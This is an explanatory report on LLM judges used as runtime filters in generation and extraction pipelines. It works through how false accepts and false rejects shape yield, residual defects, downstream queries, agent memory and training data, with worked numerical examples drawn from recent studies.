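# LLM judges as runtime filters in production pipelines: how their errors reach accepted outputs and how to catch them

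## What changes when an LLM judge decides which outputs go through

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess a piece of text, usually another model's output, against written criteria. It returns a score or a verdict, often with a short justification. The practice comes from benchmark testing, where in 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had language models grade chatbots' answers in place of human raters. Developers have since put judges inside production pipelines, where a judge "does not merely measure quality, it decides which answer ships" (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026, *When the Judge Should Not Decide*). One model, the generator, produces an output such as an answer or a database record, and the judge's verdict determines whether that output reaches its user, goes back for another attempt or is blocked. A judge used this way is a runtime filter.

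### One record, from source to verdict

*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline. It is meant to build a database of experiments on the chemical recycling of PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles, from results scattered over hundreds of papers. The software converts each paper to plain text, cuts it into chunks of about ten sentences and gives each chunk an identifier. The generator, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the chunks, instructions, one worked example and a schema of 12 fields, including catalyst, solvent, temperature, reaction time, three masses and yield. It returns a record for each experiment, with the identifiers of the chunks that support it.

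Suppose one of these records describes a run with zinc acetate as the catalyst, in ethylene glycol at 190 °C. The chemists gave quantities in grams once, in the methods section, and listed only ratios in the results table. A generator that reads the right row but converts the ratio wrongly will produce a record with the wrong catalyst mass but no other errors. The record is well formed and chemically plausible, so a format check won't catch the error. bin Javaid and colleagues suspect that many of their errors arose this way. The judge proposed more corrections to catalyst mass (508) and solvent mass (327) than to anything else.

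The record next goes to the judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Its prompt contains the record and the whole paper, with instructions to check each field against the text, write a critique of two to five sentences that cites particular chunks, and only then accept or reject the record. The judge also proposes a corrected value for any field it finds unsupported. It accepted 2,661 of 3,942 records as written (67.5%), rejected 1,202 with a correction (30.5%), and rejected 79 outright (2.0%).

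Pipelines also differ in what the verdict covers. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) distinguishes a single score for the whole output from a separate score for each field. When the verdict decides what goes through, rejecting the whole zinc acetate record for a wrong mass also discards the correct temperature and yield, whereas rejecting only the mass field leaves one cell empty. However, a judge that scores every field in one call tends to divide its capacity poorly among them.

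Many judges also give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold for passing. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documentation describes a guardrail of this kind for its gateway, software that sits between an application and the companies whose models it uses. An administrator writes the criteria and gives them weights that add up to 100. The judge scores the response from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the gateway compares the weighted total with a threshold, 80 by default. The sample configuration gives helpfulness, which includes correctness, a weight of 60 and tone a weight of 40. With these weights, a high tone score can let through an answer of doubtful correctness. For example, a response that scores 70 for helpfulness and 100 for tone gets 82 and passes.

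### What can follow a verdict

LiteLLM offers two actions for a score below the threshold. In block mode the application receives an error (HTTP 422) with the judge's scores attached, and the response never arrives. In log mode the response goes through unchanged and the gateway merely records the verdict. The judge, the prompt and the threshold can be identical in both, but only in block mode is the judge a runtime filter. (The gateway can also run the judge before or alongside the main model, in which case the judge assesses the user's request. If the judge call itself fails, the response goes through.)

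Across pipelines, the usual actions are these:

- Deliver the output as it stands.
- Retry, often with the judge's objection added to the generator's prompt. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), where one model puts technical accounts of an AI system's predictions into plain language, a second model's accept or reject determines whether the text goes to the reader or back for revision.
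- Drop the output. The pipeline in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) extracts facts from medical consultations, and its audit stage removed 9 facts as unsupported, 62 as not something a clinical note would record and 43 as duplicates.
- Send it to a person. Blandon Restrepo and Nagib, in *Unlocking the Archives*, describe a pipeline that the software company Databricks built with the nonprofit MapAid to catalogue scanned documents about groundwater in Sudan. Classifications that score below a threshold go to manual review.
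- Log only. bin Javaid and colleagues released every raw record, including the rejected ones, with the judge's verdicts and proposed corrections alongside.

Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the manual page of a software library for checking model outputs, lists some finer-grained options, including replacing a bad value with a corrected one and removing only the field that failed. Bin Javaid and colleagues decided against automatic replacement because their judge raises some false alarms, and "correcting" a sound value puts a new error into the data.

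The damage from a mistaken verdict therefore depends on what the pipeline does with it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing only the rule for using the verdict, while keeping the same judge and candidate answers. Their judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, picked one answer from several. When it could choose freely, it got 15.67% exactly right on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different documents. A majority vote among the candidates did about as well (15.33%). They then let the judge overrule the majority only where its preferred answer appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority's answer did not. With this rule and a similar condition on using a repaired answer, the score rose to 17.33%. On a separate set of 30 questions, the unrestricted judge scored 10 points below the majority vote. These differences are small,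 five questions out of 300 and three out of 30, and choosing among candidates is a somewhat different task from accepting or rejecting one output. Still, measuring the judge's agreement with human raters would not have revealed the effect of changing the rule, because the judge stayed the same.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An output is either acceptable or defective, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. The table counts the four combinations for 1,000 outputs, 250 of them defective. The judge accepts 90% of the acceptable outputs and 30% of the defective ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these rates as its running example.

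| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | 675 (true accepts) | 75 (false rejects) | 750 |
| Defective output | 75 (false accepts) | 175 (true rejects) | 250 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A false accept is a defective output that the judge accepts, and a false reject is an acceptable output that it rejects. The true accept rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, which in the table is 675 of 750, or 90%. The false accept rate is the share of defective outputs that it accepts, 75 of 250, or 30%.

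The remaining quantities describe the pipeline. The base defect rate, 25% in the table, is the share of the generator's outputs that are defective before filtering. The residual defect rate is the share of accepted outputs that are defective, which is 75 of 750, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the false accept rate because both have the same 75 outputs in the numerator, but the residual defect rate measures how often people who receive the pipeline's results get a defective one. Yield is the share of items for which the pipeline delivers an accepted output, 75% here without retries. A high yield is not evidence of quality because yield includes false accepts.

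Overall agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for the two rates. The judge in the table judges 850 of 1,000 outputs correctly, or 85%, and a judge with twice as many false accepts and no false rejects would score the same. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by the engineer Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, likewise advises against using raw agreement when good and bad outputs are unequal in number, and recommends measuring precision and recall separately.

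The literature has no settled vocabulary for these errors. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the true accept rate, their specificity is one minus the false accept rate, and a false positive would be a bad output that passes. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a set of answers by Husain and Shreya Shankar, "positive" means that an error is present, so a false positive is a good output that the judge flags. For bin Javaid and colleagues, who score extraction against their reference data, a false positive is an invalid extracted record, which is the generator's mistake and involves no judge. A reader who carries a "false positive rate of 5%" from one of these works to another may get the meaning backwards. This report treats "acceptable" as the positive class and mostly describes errors using the words "accept" and "reject".

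### A distorted number or a missing record

Developers can use the same judge to evaluate outputs or to filter them at runtime. In evaluation, the judge grades outputs from a test set, or outputs that users have already received, and the team calculates the share that pass. The judge's errors distort this pass rate. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system is 2.0 percentage points better than the old one. If the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good output when it comes from the new version, the team measures a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

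That can be a costly mistake, since the team may shelve the better version. But the outputs are all still there, and the number can often be repaired. The share *p* that the judge passes is the true accept rate times the acceptable share, plus the false accept rate times the defective share. Lee and colleagues solve this for the acceptable share, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

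acceptable share = (*p* − false accept rate) / (true accept rate − false accept rate)

With the judge from the table and a generator that is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 84% of outputs. The formula gives (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.90, which matches the generator's true accuracy. In practice, the judge's two pass rates (0.90 and 0.30) are estimates from a human-labeled sample, so the result has a margin of error.

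This correction doesn't work for a runtime filter, because the formula recovers how many outputs were acceptable but not which ones. At a base defect rate of 25% in the table, the judge's two kinds of error cancel, so it passes 750 of 1,000 outputs, the same number as are actually acceptable. It therefore reports the right accuracy as an evaluator, but as a filter it delivers 75 defective outputs and loses 75 good ones.

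Rejected outputs are also hard to study, because once a pipeline drops them, usually nobody has a reason to look at them. In the medical pipeline of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician reviewed ten extracted facts and found that the quotations cited by the extractor supported all ten. The audit stage had also kept all ten, so the sample could not show whether the audit catches bad facts or whether the 114 discarded facts should have been discarded.

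bin Javaid and colleagues kept their rejects, which makes a check possible. Before the full run they reviewed 112 records from a benchmark by hand, including all 12 that both the judge and a simpler string-matching program had flagged. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 of the 112. Of those 96, 49 were records that both graders had accepted and 43 were records where the graders had disagreed, which leaves 4. So on 8 of the 12 records that both graders flagged, the human reviewers sided with neither. Twelve records are too few for a rate, and the reviewers also found that about half of the judge's proposed corrections were real fixes. But a team that had simply deleted everything the judge rejected in the full run would have thrown away 1,281 records, probably with a fair number of good ones among them, and would have had no means of finding out.

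Some systems use a judge for both purposes. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) explores a grading model that corrects extracted values and also monitors performance. A judge that grades outputs it has already accepted will tend to approve them again, including those it accepted wrongly. Blandon Restrepo and Nagib report that 95% of their classifications were rated "excellent" or "good", but the judge itself gave those ratings, so they are not an independent measure of accuracy.

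### Whether a judge belongs in the request path

Husain's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, on hamel.dev, concludes that an LLM judge that is slow, or that may give different verdicts on the same output, should hardly ever filter responses before the user sees them. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, on the same site, reserves the word "guardrail" for checks that run before the user sees anything. These checks are typically deterministic and take a few milliseconds, such as a search for forbidden words or a test that the output is valid code. Teams treat a guardrail that blocks a good output as a bug. Evaluators run later and can be slow, and Husain places LLM judges in this group.

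Husain makes exceptions to this position, allowing an inline judge where the time budget and reliability targets permit one, or as a second stage that checks only borderline cases. Husain also acknowledges that which error is worse depends on the field. In medical advice, letting a bad answer through may do more harm than blocking a good one, while the reverse may be true in creative writing. LiteLLM's guardrail, by contrast, blocks by default and can cut off a response mid-stream.

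The main reply to Husain is that many pipelines have no waiting user. Extraction jobs run in batches, and can run overnight. The groundwater pipeline of Blandon Restrepo and Nagib, which has a judge as a built-in stage, processed 654 documents and 5,570 pages in under three hours, and taking six would have mattered little. In *DTScribe* (2026), a system that uses locally run models to report on digital twins (software replicas of physical systems), adding a judge loop raised processing time from 317.5 seconds to as much as 905.1 and improved extraction accuracy by around 2% on average. *DTScribe* recommends leaving the judge out where speed matters, such as in continuous automated reporting, but keeps it in the overall design.

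Batch processing resolves the objection about speed, but it does much less about unreliability and makes wrong rejections harder to notice. A user who gets an error message knows that something went wrong and can complain or try again, but when a batch job drops a good record, no one is waiting for the missing database row. A batch schedule does leave time to check rejected records again before deleting them, which is not possible in a system that must answer within a second or two.

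## How the judge's errors enter the accepted results

The number of defects in the accepted data depends on the generator as well as the judge. Call the base defect rate *d*, the true accept rate *t* and the false accept rate *f*. Of everything the generator produces, false accepts then make up *df* and true accepts (1 − *d*)*t*. If each item gets only one attempt, the yield is the sum of the two:

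yield = *df* + (1 − *d*)*t*

The residual defect rate is the defective part of that sum:

residual defect rate = *df* / (*df* + (1 − *d*)*t*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Before the verdict, the probability that an output is defective is *d*, and after an accept it is the residual defect rate. The same reasoning applied to rejections gives:

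share of rejections that are wrong = (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *t*) + *d*(1 − *f*))

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same two products, *df* and (1 − *d*)*t*, and extends them to pipelines that make repeated attempts.

### Ten thousand records

Suppose a pipeline extracts 10,000 records, and its judge accepts 95% of the correct records and 30% of the incorrect ones. The table shows the results for a generator that gets 10% of records wrong and for one that gets 2% wrong.

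| | *d* = 10% | *d* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Good records accepted | 8,550 | 9,310 |
| Bad records accepted | 300 | 60 |
| Good records rejected | 450 | 490 |
| Bad records rejected | 700 | 140 |
| Yield | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Residual defect rate | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 39% | 78% |

The odds that an accepted record is bad are *d*/(1 − *d*) multiplied by *f*/*t*, where the first factor depends on the generator and the second on the judge. Here *f*/*t* is 0.32, so the judge's acceptance cuts the odds of a defect to about a third, whatever the base rate. With the weaker generator, the odds fall from 1 to 9 before judging to 1 to 28.5 after acceptance.

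When the source is poor, most of the records a judge accepts can still be wrong. Schreiber and Amsterdamer (2026), in *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)*, consider a source that is right only 10% of the time and a verifier that misjudges 20% of right records and 20% of wrong ones. A record from this source has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 chance of being wrong and passing, and a 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance of being right and passing, so a record that passes is more likely wrong than right.

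A judge's precision, the share of its accepts that are correct, therefore also depends on how many of the records in a dataset are bad. The judge in the table has a precision of 96.6% when 10% of records are bad, but would have a precision of 76% on a test set that is half bad. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this point about precision, raw accuracy and the F1 score, and recommends the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, which stays the same when the share of bad records changes. That average is a sensible way to compare judges, but whoever runs a filter still needs to know *t* and *f* separately.

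A judge with perfect precision can still reject many good outputs. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 292 attempts to reconcile clashing edits to the same code. The judge accepted no bad resolutions but rejected 64 of about 181 good ones. This is tolerable in evaluation, since the measured success rate can only be too low. In a filter, the same judge would discard about a third of the good work, and 64 of its 175 rejections (37%) would be wrong. Its perfect precision may not hold elsewhere, since a differently configured judge accepted two of four bad resolutions in a small separate sample.

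### When the generator improves

The judge discards about as many good records with the better generator as with the weaker one (490 against 450), because nearly all the records are good in both cases. But it catches 140 bad records, down from 700. The filter still reduces the defect rate from 2% to 0.6%, but it now discards 3.5 good records for every bad one.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a delivered defect and a lost good record are equally harmful, the filter breaks even when *d*(1 − *f*) equals (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*), which for this judge is at a base defect rate of 6.7%. Below that rate it does net harm, even before counting the price of the judge calls. At 2%, the filter is justified only if a delivered defect does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a lost record. The filter is easier to justify if a person reviews the rejected records, since a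 wrong rejection then takes only a few minutes of review, though at that defect rate nearly four in five records in the reviewer's queue will have nothing wrong with them.

This calculation assumes that the judge catches the same share of the better generator's mistakes as it did of the old one's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can miss far more of a stronger generator's mistakes. They had 15 models solve problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge the solutions of all the others. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the false accept rate in mathematics rose from 0.32 when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions to 0.83 when the stronger Qwen3-32B did. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early and reason consistently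 from it, so their wrong solutions read like correct ones.

With *f* at 0.83, *d* at 2% and *t* unchanged, the judge in the running example would accept 166 bad records and stop 34, while rejecting 490 good ones. The residual defect rate would be 1.8%, barely below the 2% without a filter. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges recognise good answers slightly more often when the generator is strong. But even with *t* at 0.99, the filter would reject 98 good records to stop 34 bad ones. The models in the study are old, and a newer judge would presumably do better against the same generator. However, a team that upgrades its generator but not its judge is in the position the study describes.

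The filter's benefit shrank accordingly. When GPT-4o judged answers to fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering helped weak and middling generators most. It narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. For strong generators, replacing a small judge with GPT-4o made little difference, because neither judge caught many of their errors.

A change of inputs can shift the rates just as much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests a pipeline that flags clinical notes with missing facts, using both constructed benchmark notes and real ones. On the benchmark, it caught 24.6% of the defective notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. On real notes, with the same rule, it caught 51.7% and wrongly flagged 22.4%. Some of the real notes counted as clean probably had omissions that nobody had found, so the true false-alarm rate may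 be lower. Still, a team that planned for the benchmark's 2.7% would have had far more notes rejected than it expected.

### Clean on average, poor in one group

Judges make more mistakes on some kinds of item than on others. Zhou and colleagues found that the true accept rate falls as problems get harder, while the false accept rate shows no steady trend. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems. Mistakes of this kind appeared in 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the judges rejected some correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because they used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges typically agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of responses in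 most languages it covered, but on noticeably fewer in Igbo.

An overall error rate does not show this. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records come from unusual sources, such as old scanned papers with odd table layouts. The totals below match those in the running example at *d* = 10%.

| | Common | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good / bad before filtering | 8,400 / 600 | 600 / 400 | 9,000 / 1,000 |
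| Good / bad after filtering | 8,190 / 100 | 360 / 200 | 8,550 / 300 |
| True accept rate | 97.5% | 60% | 95% |
| False accept rate | 17% | 50% | 30% |
| Yield | 92% | 56% | 88.5% |
| Residual defect rate | 1.2% | 36% | 3.4% |

The accepted data is 96.6% clean, yet more than a third of the accepted unusual records are wrong. The filter hardly improved that group, which was 40% bad before filtering, and it rejected 240 of the group's 600 good records. A random sample of 100 accepted records will include about six unusual ones, too few to reveal the problem.

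A filter can even raise a group's error rate if the judge accepts the group's bad items more readily than its good ones, so that *f*/*t* is greater than one. Zhou and colleagues found judges performing below chance on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, as measured by the average of *t* and 1 − *f*. A below-chance score means that *f* exceeds *t*, so filtering raises the share of errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found something similar in an older setting, where a model withholds the predictions it is least sure of. Across five image and text datasets, withholding predictions raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell.

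When the judge rejects good records, their absence also distorts whatever people later calculate from the data. Counts can still look accurate, because the bad records that the judge accepts partly offset the good ones it rejects. In the example, the judge accepts 560 unusual records, which is close to the true number of good ones, 600.

The judge's rejections bias an average when they correlate with the quantity being averaged. Suppose that half of the 600 good unusual records describe reactions that break down 90% of the plastic and half describe reactions that break down 50%, so the true average is 70%. If the judge rejects many of the high figures as implausible, accepting only 90 of those 300 records but 270 of the others, the average over the 360 accepted good records is 60%. Checking the accepted data would not reveal this error, because all 360 records are correct and the error comes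 entirely from the good records that the judge rejected.

*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) documents such an effect in real data. It uses language models to infer voters' demographic groups from their names. One of the models, Haiku, answered "Unknown" for some names, and the voters left without a label differed from the rest in ways that biased later estimates. In the study, a correction based on a single set of error rates couldn't remove this bias. Lee and colleagues' formula for repairing a pass rate is this kind of correction, since it assumes one *t* and one *f* for all items. The voter study covers one US state and two outcomes, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

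*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that labelling errors can bias a later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are right. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the effect of errors on a standard regression depends on whether they are related to the explanatory variables, the true outcome or any hidden factor that affects the result. They often will be if the judge makes more mistakes on hard or unusual items. These relationships also differ between models, so changing the judge can change a study's conclusion even when the underlying facts stay the same.

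### What a database returns

People who use a record that has passed seldom see how doubtful the verdict was, and the verdict may even lend the record false support. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a model to check it. The model passed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped columns and rows that put the wrong contents in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells, so anyone who later looked at the table would have seen wrong values with references beside them.

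Most people query a database rather than read it record by record, and a query can magnify a verification error or make it harmless. Schreiber and Amsterdamer illustrate this with a query for company founders. Suppose ten records each name the same person as the founder of a different company. That person is a founder if at least one record is correct. If the verifier accepts all ten, the query lists the person wrongly only if all ten verdicts are wrong. But if it rejects all ten, a single wrong rejection means that a real founder is missing from the results.

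The same "at least one" logic makes errors more likely if the person never founded anything and all ten records are bad. With a false accept rate of 30% and independent verdicts, the chance that at least one bad record gets through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A query that combines records, by contrast, requires every one of them to be right. If an answer needs three good records and the judge accepts each with probability 0.95, 14% of the correct answers are lost. If 3.4% of accepted records are bad and the defects are spread evenly, about 10% of the answers returned rely on at least one bad record.

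Schreiber and Amsterdamer measured the effect on NELL, a database of facts gathered automatically from the web. They queried it for combinations of team, sport and league linked by a common athlete. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, first checked the 322 relevant records. All the answers returned were correct, but one correct answer in ten was missing. Collecting 100 crowdsourced votes on records their algorithm selected raised the share of correct answers found from 90% to 96.6%.

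A stronger judge didn't necessarily recover lost correct answers. In another trial, a simple anomaly detector did the first check and Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked selected records. This removed the remaining wrong answers, but the share of correct answers found stayed at 83.3%.

Their algorithm selects records using a worst-case score. Suppose an answer depends on three accepted records whose verdicts have error probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Among the cases where the answer would be wrong, the one that best fits the verdicts is that only the third record is bad. The score is the probability of these verdicts in that case, 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.224. Oddly, a recheck that cuts the first record's error probability from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the score to 0.288, because the bad case then fits the verdicts better. The score is not the probability that the answer is wrong, which also depends on the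 base defect rate, but it does identify the third record as the most informative one to recheck.

The method doesn't cover queries about absence, such as which catalysts nobody has tried above 200 °C. For those, a false reject adds a wrong answer to the results, because the judge has removed the experiment that would have ruled the catalyst out.

### A false accept in an agent's memory

Some pipelines feed accepted outputs back to the model that produced them. Agents that work in a terminal, a code repository or a web browser often keep notes on earlier tasks to use in later ones. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that filters a table in an administration page, edits the first row and gets a confirmation message. If the agent stores "edit the first row after filtering" as a lesson, it will change the wrong entry when a table is sorted differently.

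In MemGuard, a language model scores each completed task for success, supporting evidence, valid execution and usefulness elsewhere. Lessons from the task become active memories only if the overall score and the confidence are both high enough. The system stores the scores with each memory and uses them later, for example to rank memories when the agent looks something up and to settle conflicts between them. The comparison system, a verifier-only filter, uses the verdict only to decide whether to admit a memory.

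Wang and colleagues checked 800 of the judge's verdicts by hand, found 60 false accepts, and traced what happened to them. MemGuard's additional checks kept 38 out of active memory. Of the 22 that remained, the agent later retrieved 18, 12 influenced something it did, and 6 were associated with a failed task. Those 6 are one in ten of all the false accepts and more than one in four of those that reached active memory. These are small numbers, and an association with a failure doesn't prove that the memory caused it. In a much larger comparison of 51,896 verdicts on task success with official benchmark outcomes, the false accept rate was 9.3%.

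They also corrupted some of the judge's labels at random to see how much a less accurate judge would hurt performance. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, with Qwen-3.5-Plus as the agent.

| Corrupted labels | Verifier-only filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 10% | 49.8% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 46.4% | 54.0% |
| 30% | 43.5% | 52.1% |

Without any memory, the same agent succeeded on 44.2% of the tasks, so at 30% corruption it did slightly worse with memories from the simple filter than with none. The same was true on two of the other three benchmarks, though the differences, about one point, are no larger than the usual variation between runs. MemGuard stayed well above the no-memory result on all four. But random corruption is a mild test, because real judges repeat their mistakes on similar items. Wang and colleagues say their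 results offer no guarantee against such systematic errors.

### Accepted outputs as training data

Developers also use accepted outputs to train the next version of the generator. A habit a model has learned from thousands of examples is much harder to remove than a bad memory, which someone can delete once they find it.

If a generator were trained on the 8,850 accepted records from the running example until it imitated them perfectly, its defect rate would drop from 10% to 3.4%. But all the remaining defects would be of kinds that the judge has accepted before. If the judge's errors were random, using it to filter the new generator's output would reduce the defect rate to about 1.1%. If the judge consistently overlooks the same kinds of defect, this second pass will catch almost nothing, and a pass rate near 100% will wrongly suggest that few defects remain.

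In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the long-run effect of retraining on filtered data for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In their setup, the verifier has an estimate of the correct parameters and accepts any data point that fits that estimate closely enough. The first round of retraining on accepted points often helps because filtering removes noise. Each further round pulls the retrained model's parameters closer to the verifier's, and given enough accepted data they converge. If the verifier's parameters are wrong, the early gains level off or reverse. Making the verifier stricter changes the speed of this convergence but not its endpoint.

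They saw the same pattern in a small image generator that started from 500 real handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the best of its own output. The generator improved a lot early on and then plateaued when the verifier had been trained on plenty of real images, but it plateaued early or got worse when the verifier was weak. The plateau arose partly because the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were harder to generate. A generator rarely trained on such digits has little chance to improve on them, so the gaps that false rejects leave in one round of data can widen in the next.

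Language models that learn mathematics from their own accepted solutions face a similar risk. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a common method in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic check picks one that passes and one that fails, and training teaches the model to prefer the one that passed. Human experts found that even when two attempts were enough to produce a passing solution, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong, and the share rose with the number of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem and no added errors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 21.5% after the first round of training to 20.7% after the fourth.

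Rao and colleagues then replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so that the check would accept a wrong answer and reject the right one. With 16 attempts per problem, the model found a solution that matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases, and those solutions went into its training data as examples to follow. With two attempts, it did so in only 4.3% of cases, but its accuracy fell further over four rounds, from 20.0% to 12.7%, compared with 19.5% to 19.1% with 16 attempts. Rao and colleagues attributed the larger drop to a shortage of useful examples, since the model had about 3,700 training pairs with two attempts and almost 15,000 with 16.

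## What the judge is shown and which defects it misses

A judge's false accept rate depends heavily on the material in its prompt. A judge can't detect a conflict between the output and a document it wasn't given, however good the model is. Judges also often miss omissions and outdated sources, even when the prompt contains all the evidence.

### Conflicts with a source the judge never received

RAGTruth is a public collection of answers that systems wrote from retrieved passages, with the errors marked by human annotators. One user asked what a second-storey extension costs on average, and the system replied that the three passages it had retrieved gave no basis for a figure. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a judge on this answer three times without the passages, and it found nothing wrong each time. It flagged the answer when they added the passages,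 because the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The answer would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about prices. A judge that receives only the answer can't tell whether they did, so it will treat both cases alike and be wrong in one of them. A more capable judge has the same problem, and knowing what building work costs doesn't help it much, since the answer makes a claim about the passages.

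Kumar and colleagues measured how much seeing the source document helps a judge on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with human labels for whether a document supports a claim. They gave 1,100 claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy (the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash, but the choice of judge changed the score by about 0.02 in either condition.

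With the document, the judge also wrongly flagged fewer supported claims, 15% instead of 43%. In a filter, this would raise the true accept rate from 57% to 85%, and the balanced accuracies imply that the false accept rate would fall from about 42% to about 28%. If 10% of the generator's outputs were defective, nearly 8% of accepted outputs would be defective without the document and about 3.5% with it.

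A judge that isn't shown the source can also flag far too many correct outputs. On news summaries with a human label for each sentence, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences when it had no article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, the share of correct sentences it flagged fell to 31%, while the share of wrong ones fell only slightly. A filter that relied on the judge without the source would let very little through, and revising outputs based on its flags can make them worse.

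Asking the judge to look for internal contradictions can make it miss more errors. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to the uninformed judge, the share of RAGTruth errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because most of the wrong answers were internally consistent.

These last two results are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact scores because they depend on matching the errors a judge describes in its own words to the errors annotators marked. The study used a small language model to do the matching. By that method, the passages raised the share of RAGTruth errors found from 65% to 91%. A stricter method based on overlapping quotations gave 95% without the passages and 92% with them, though it counts an error as found if the judge quotes the right text, even when the complaint is about something else.

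### Wrong sources and reference answers

The judge raised more false alarms with a plausible but wrong source than with no source. Kumar and colleagues replaced the passages for RAGTruth answers with passages of similar length from another question. The judge produced 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong passages, 12.4 with no passages, and 7.5 with the right ones. It also found more of the real errors with the wrong passages than with none (76% against 61%), apparently because some of its many flags matched real errors by chance. In a pipeline, a bug that pairs outputs with the wrong documents would therefore increase rejections, and a few of those rejections would be correct.

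Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the correct source was also present. Mixing that source with up to ten others lowered recall, the share of errors found, by 2 to 5 percentage points.

Showing the judge a reference answer, a known good output for the same input, can raise or lower its accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy on the news summaries and on HaluEval QA, a set of questions that each have one correct answer.

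| What the judge receives with the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A reference summary is only one of many good ways to summarise an article, so a correct sentence may cover something the reference leaves out. The judge tends to flag such sentences as unsupported. This happened even when the judge also had the article, perhaps because two short texts are easier to compare than a short text and a long one. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%.

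On the single-answer questions, the judge is more accurate when it sees the reference. Part of the gain comes from correct answers simply repeating the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers (88%, against 85% with the source). Extracting a temperature from a paper resembles this task, while writing a report resembles the summaries. A production pipeline will rarely have a true reference, though, because it would not need to generate an answer it already had. Developers are more likely to supply a substitute, such as an older version of the record or another model's answer, which introduces its own mistakes.

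A judge that has no source can flag more correct answers when it is shown the user's question. On HaluEval QA, such a judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer, and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompts the judge to form its own answer and then treat it as the reference, much as Zhou and colleagues observed on hard problems. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

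### How much of the source, and in what form

Giving the judge the source text did not always help. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and for translations out of English, it lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points. The judge seems to use long documents poorly, which is a reason to send it less text.

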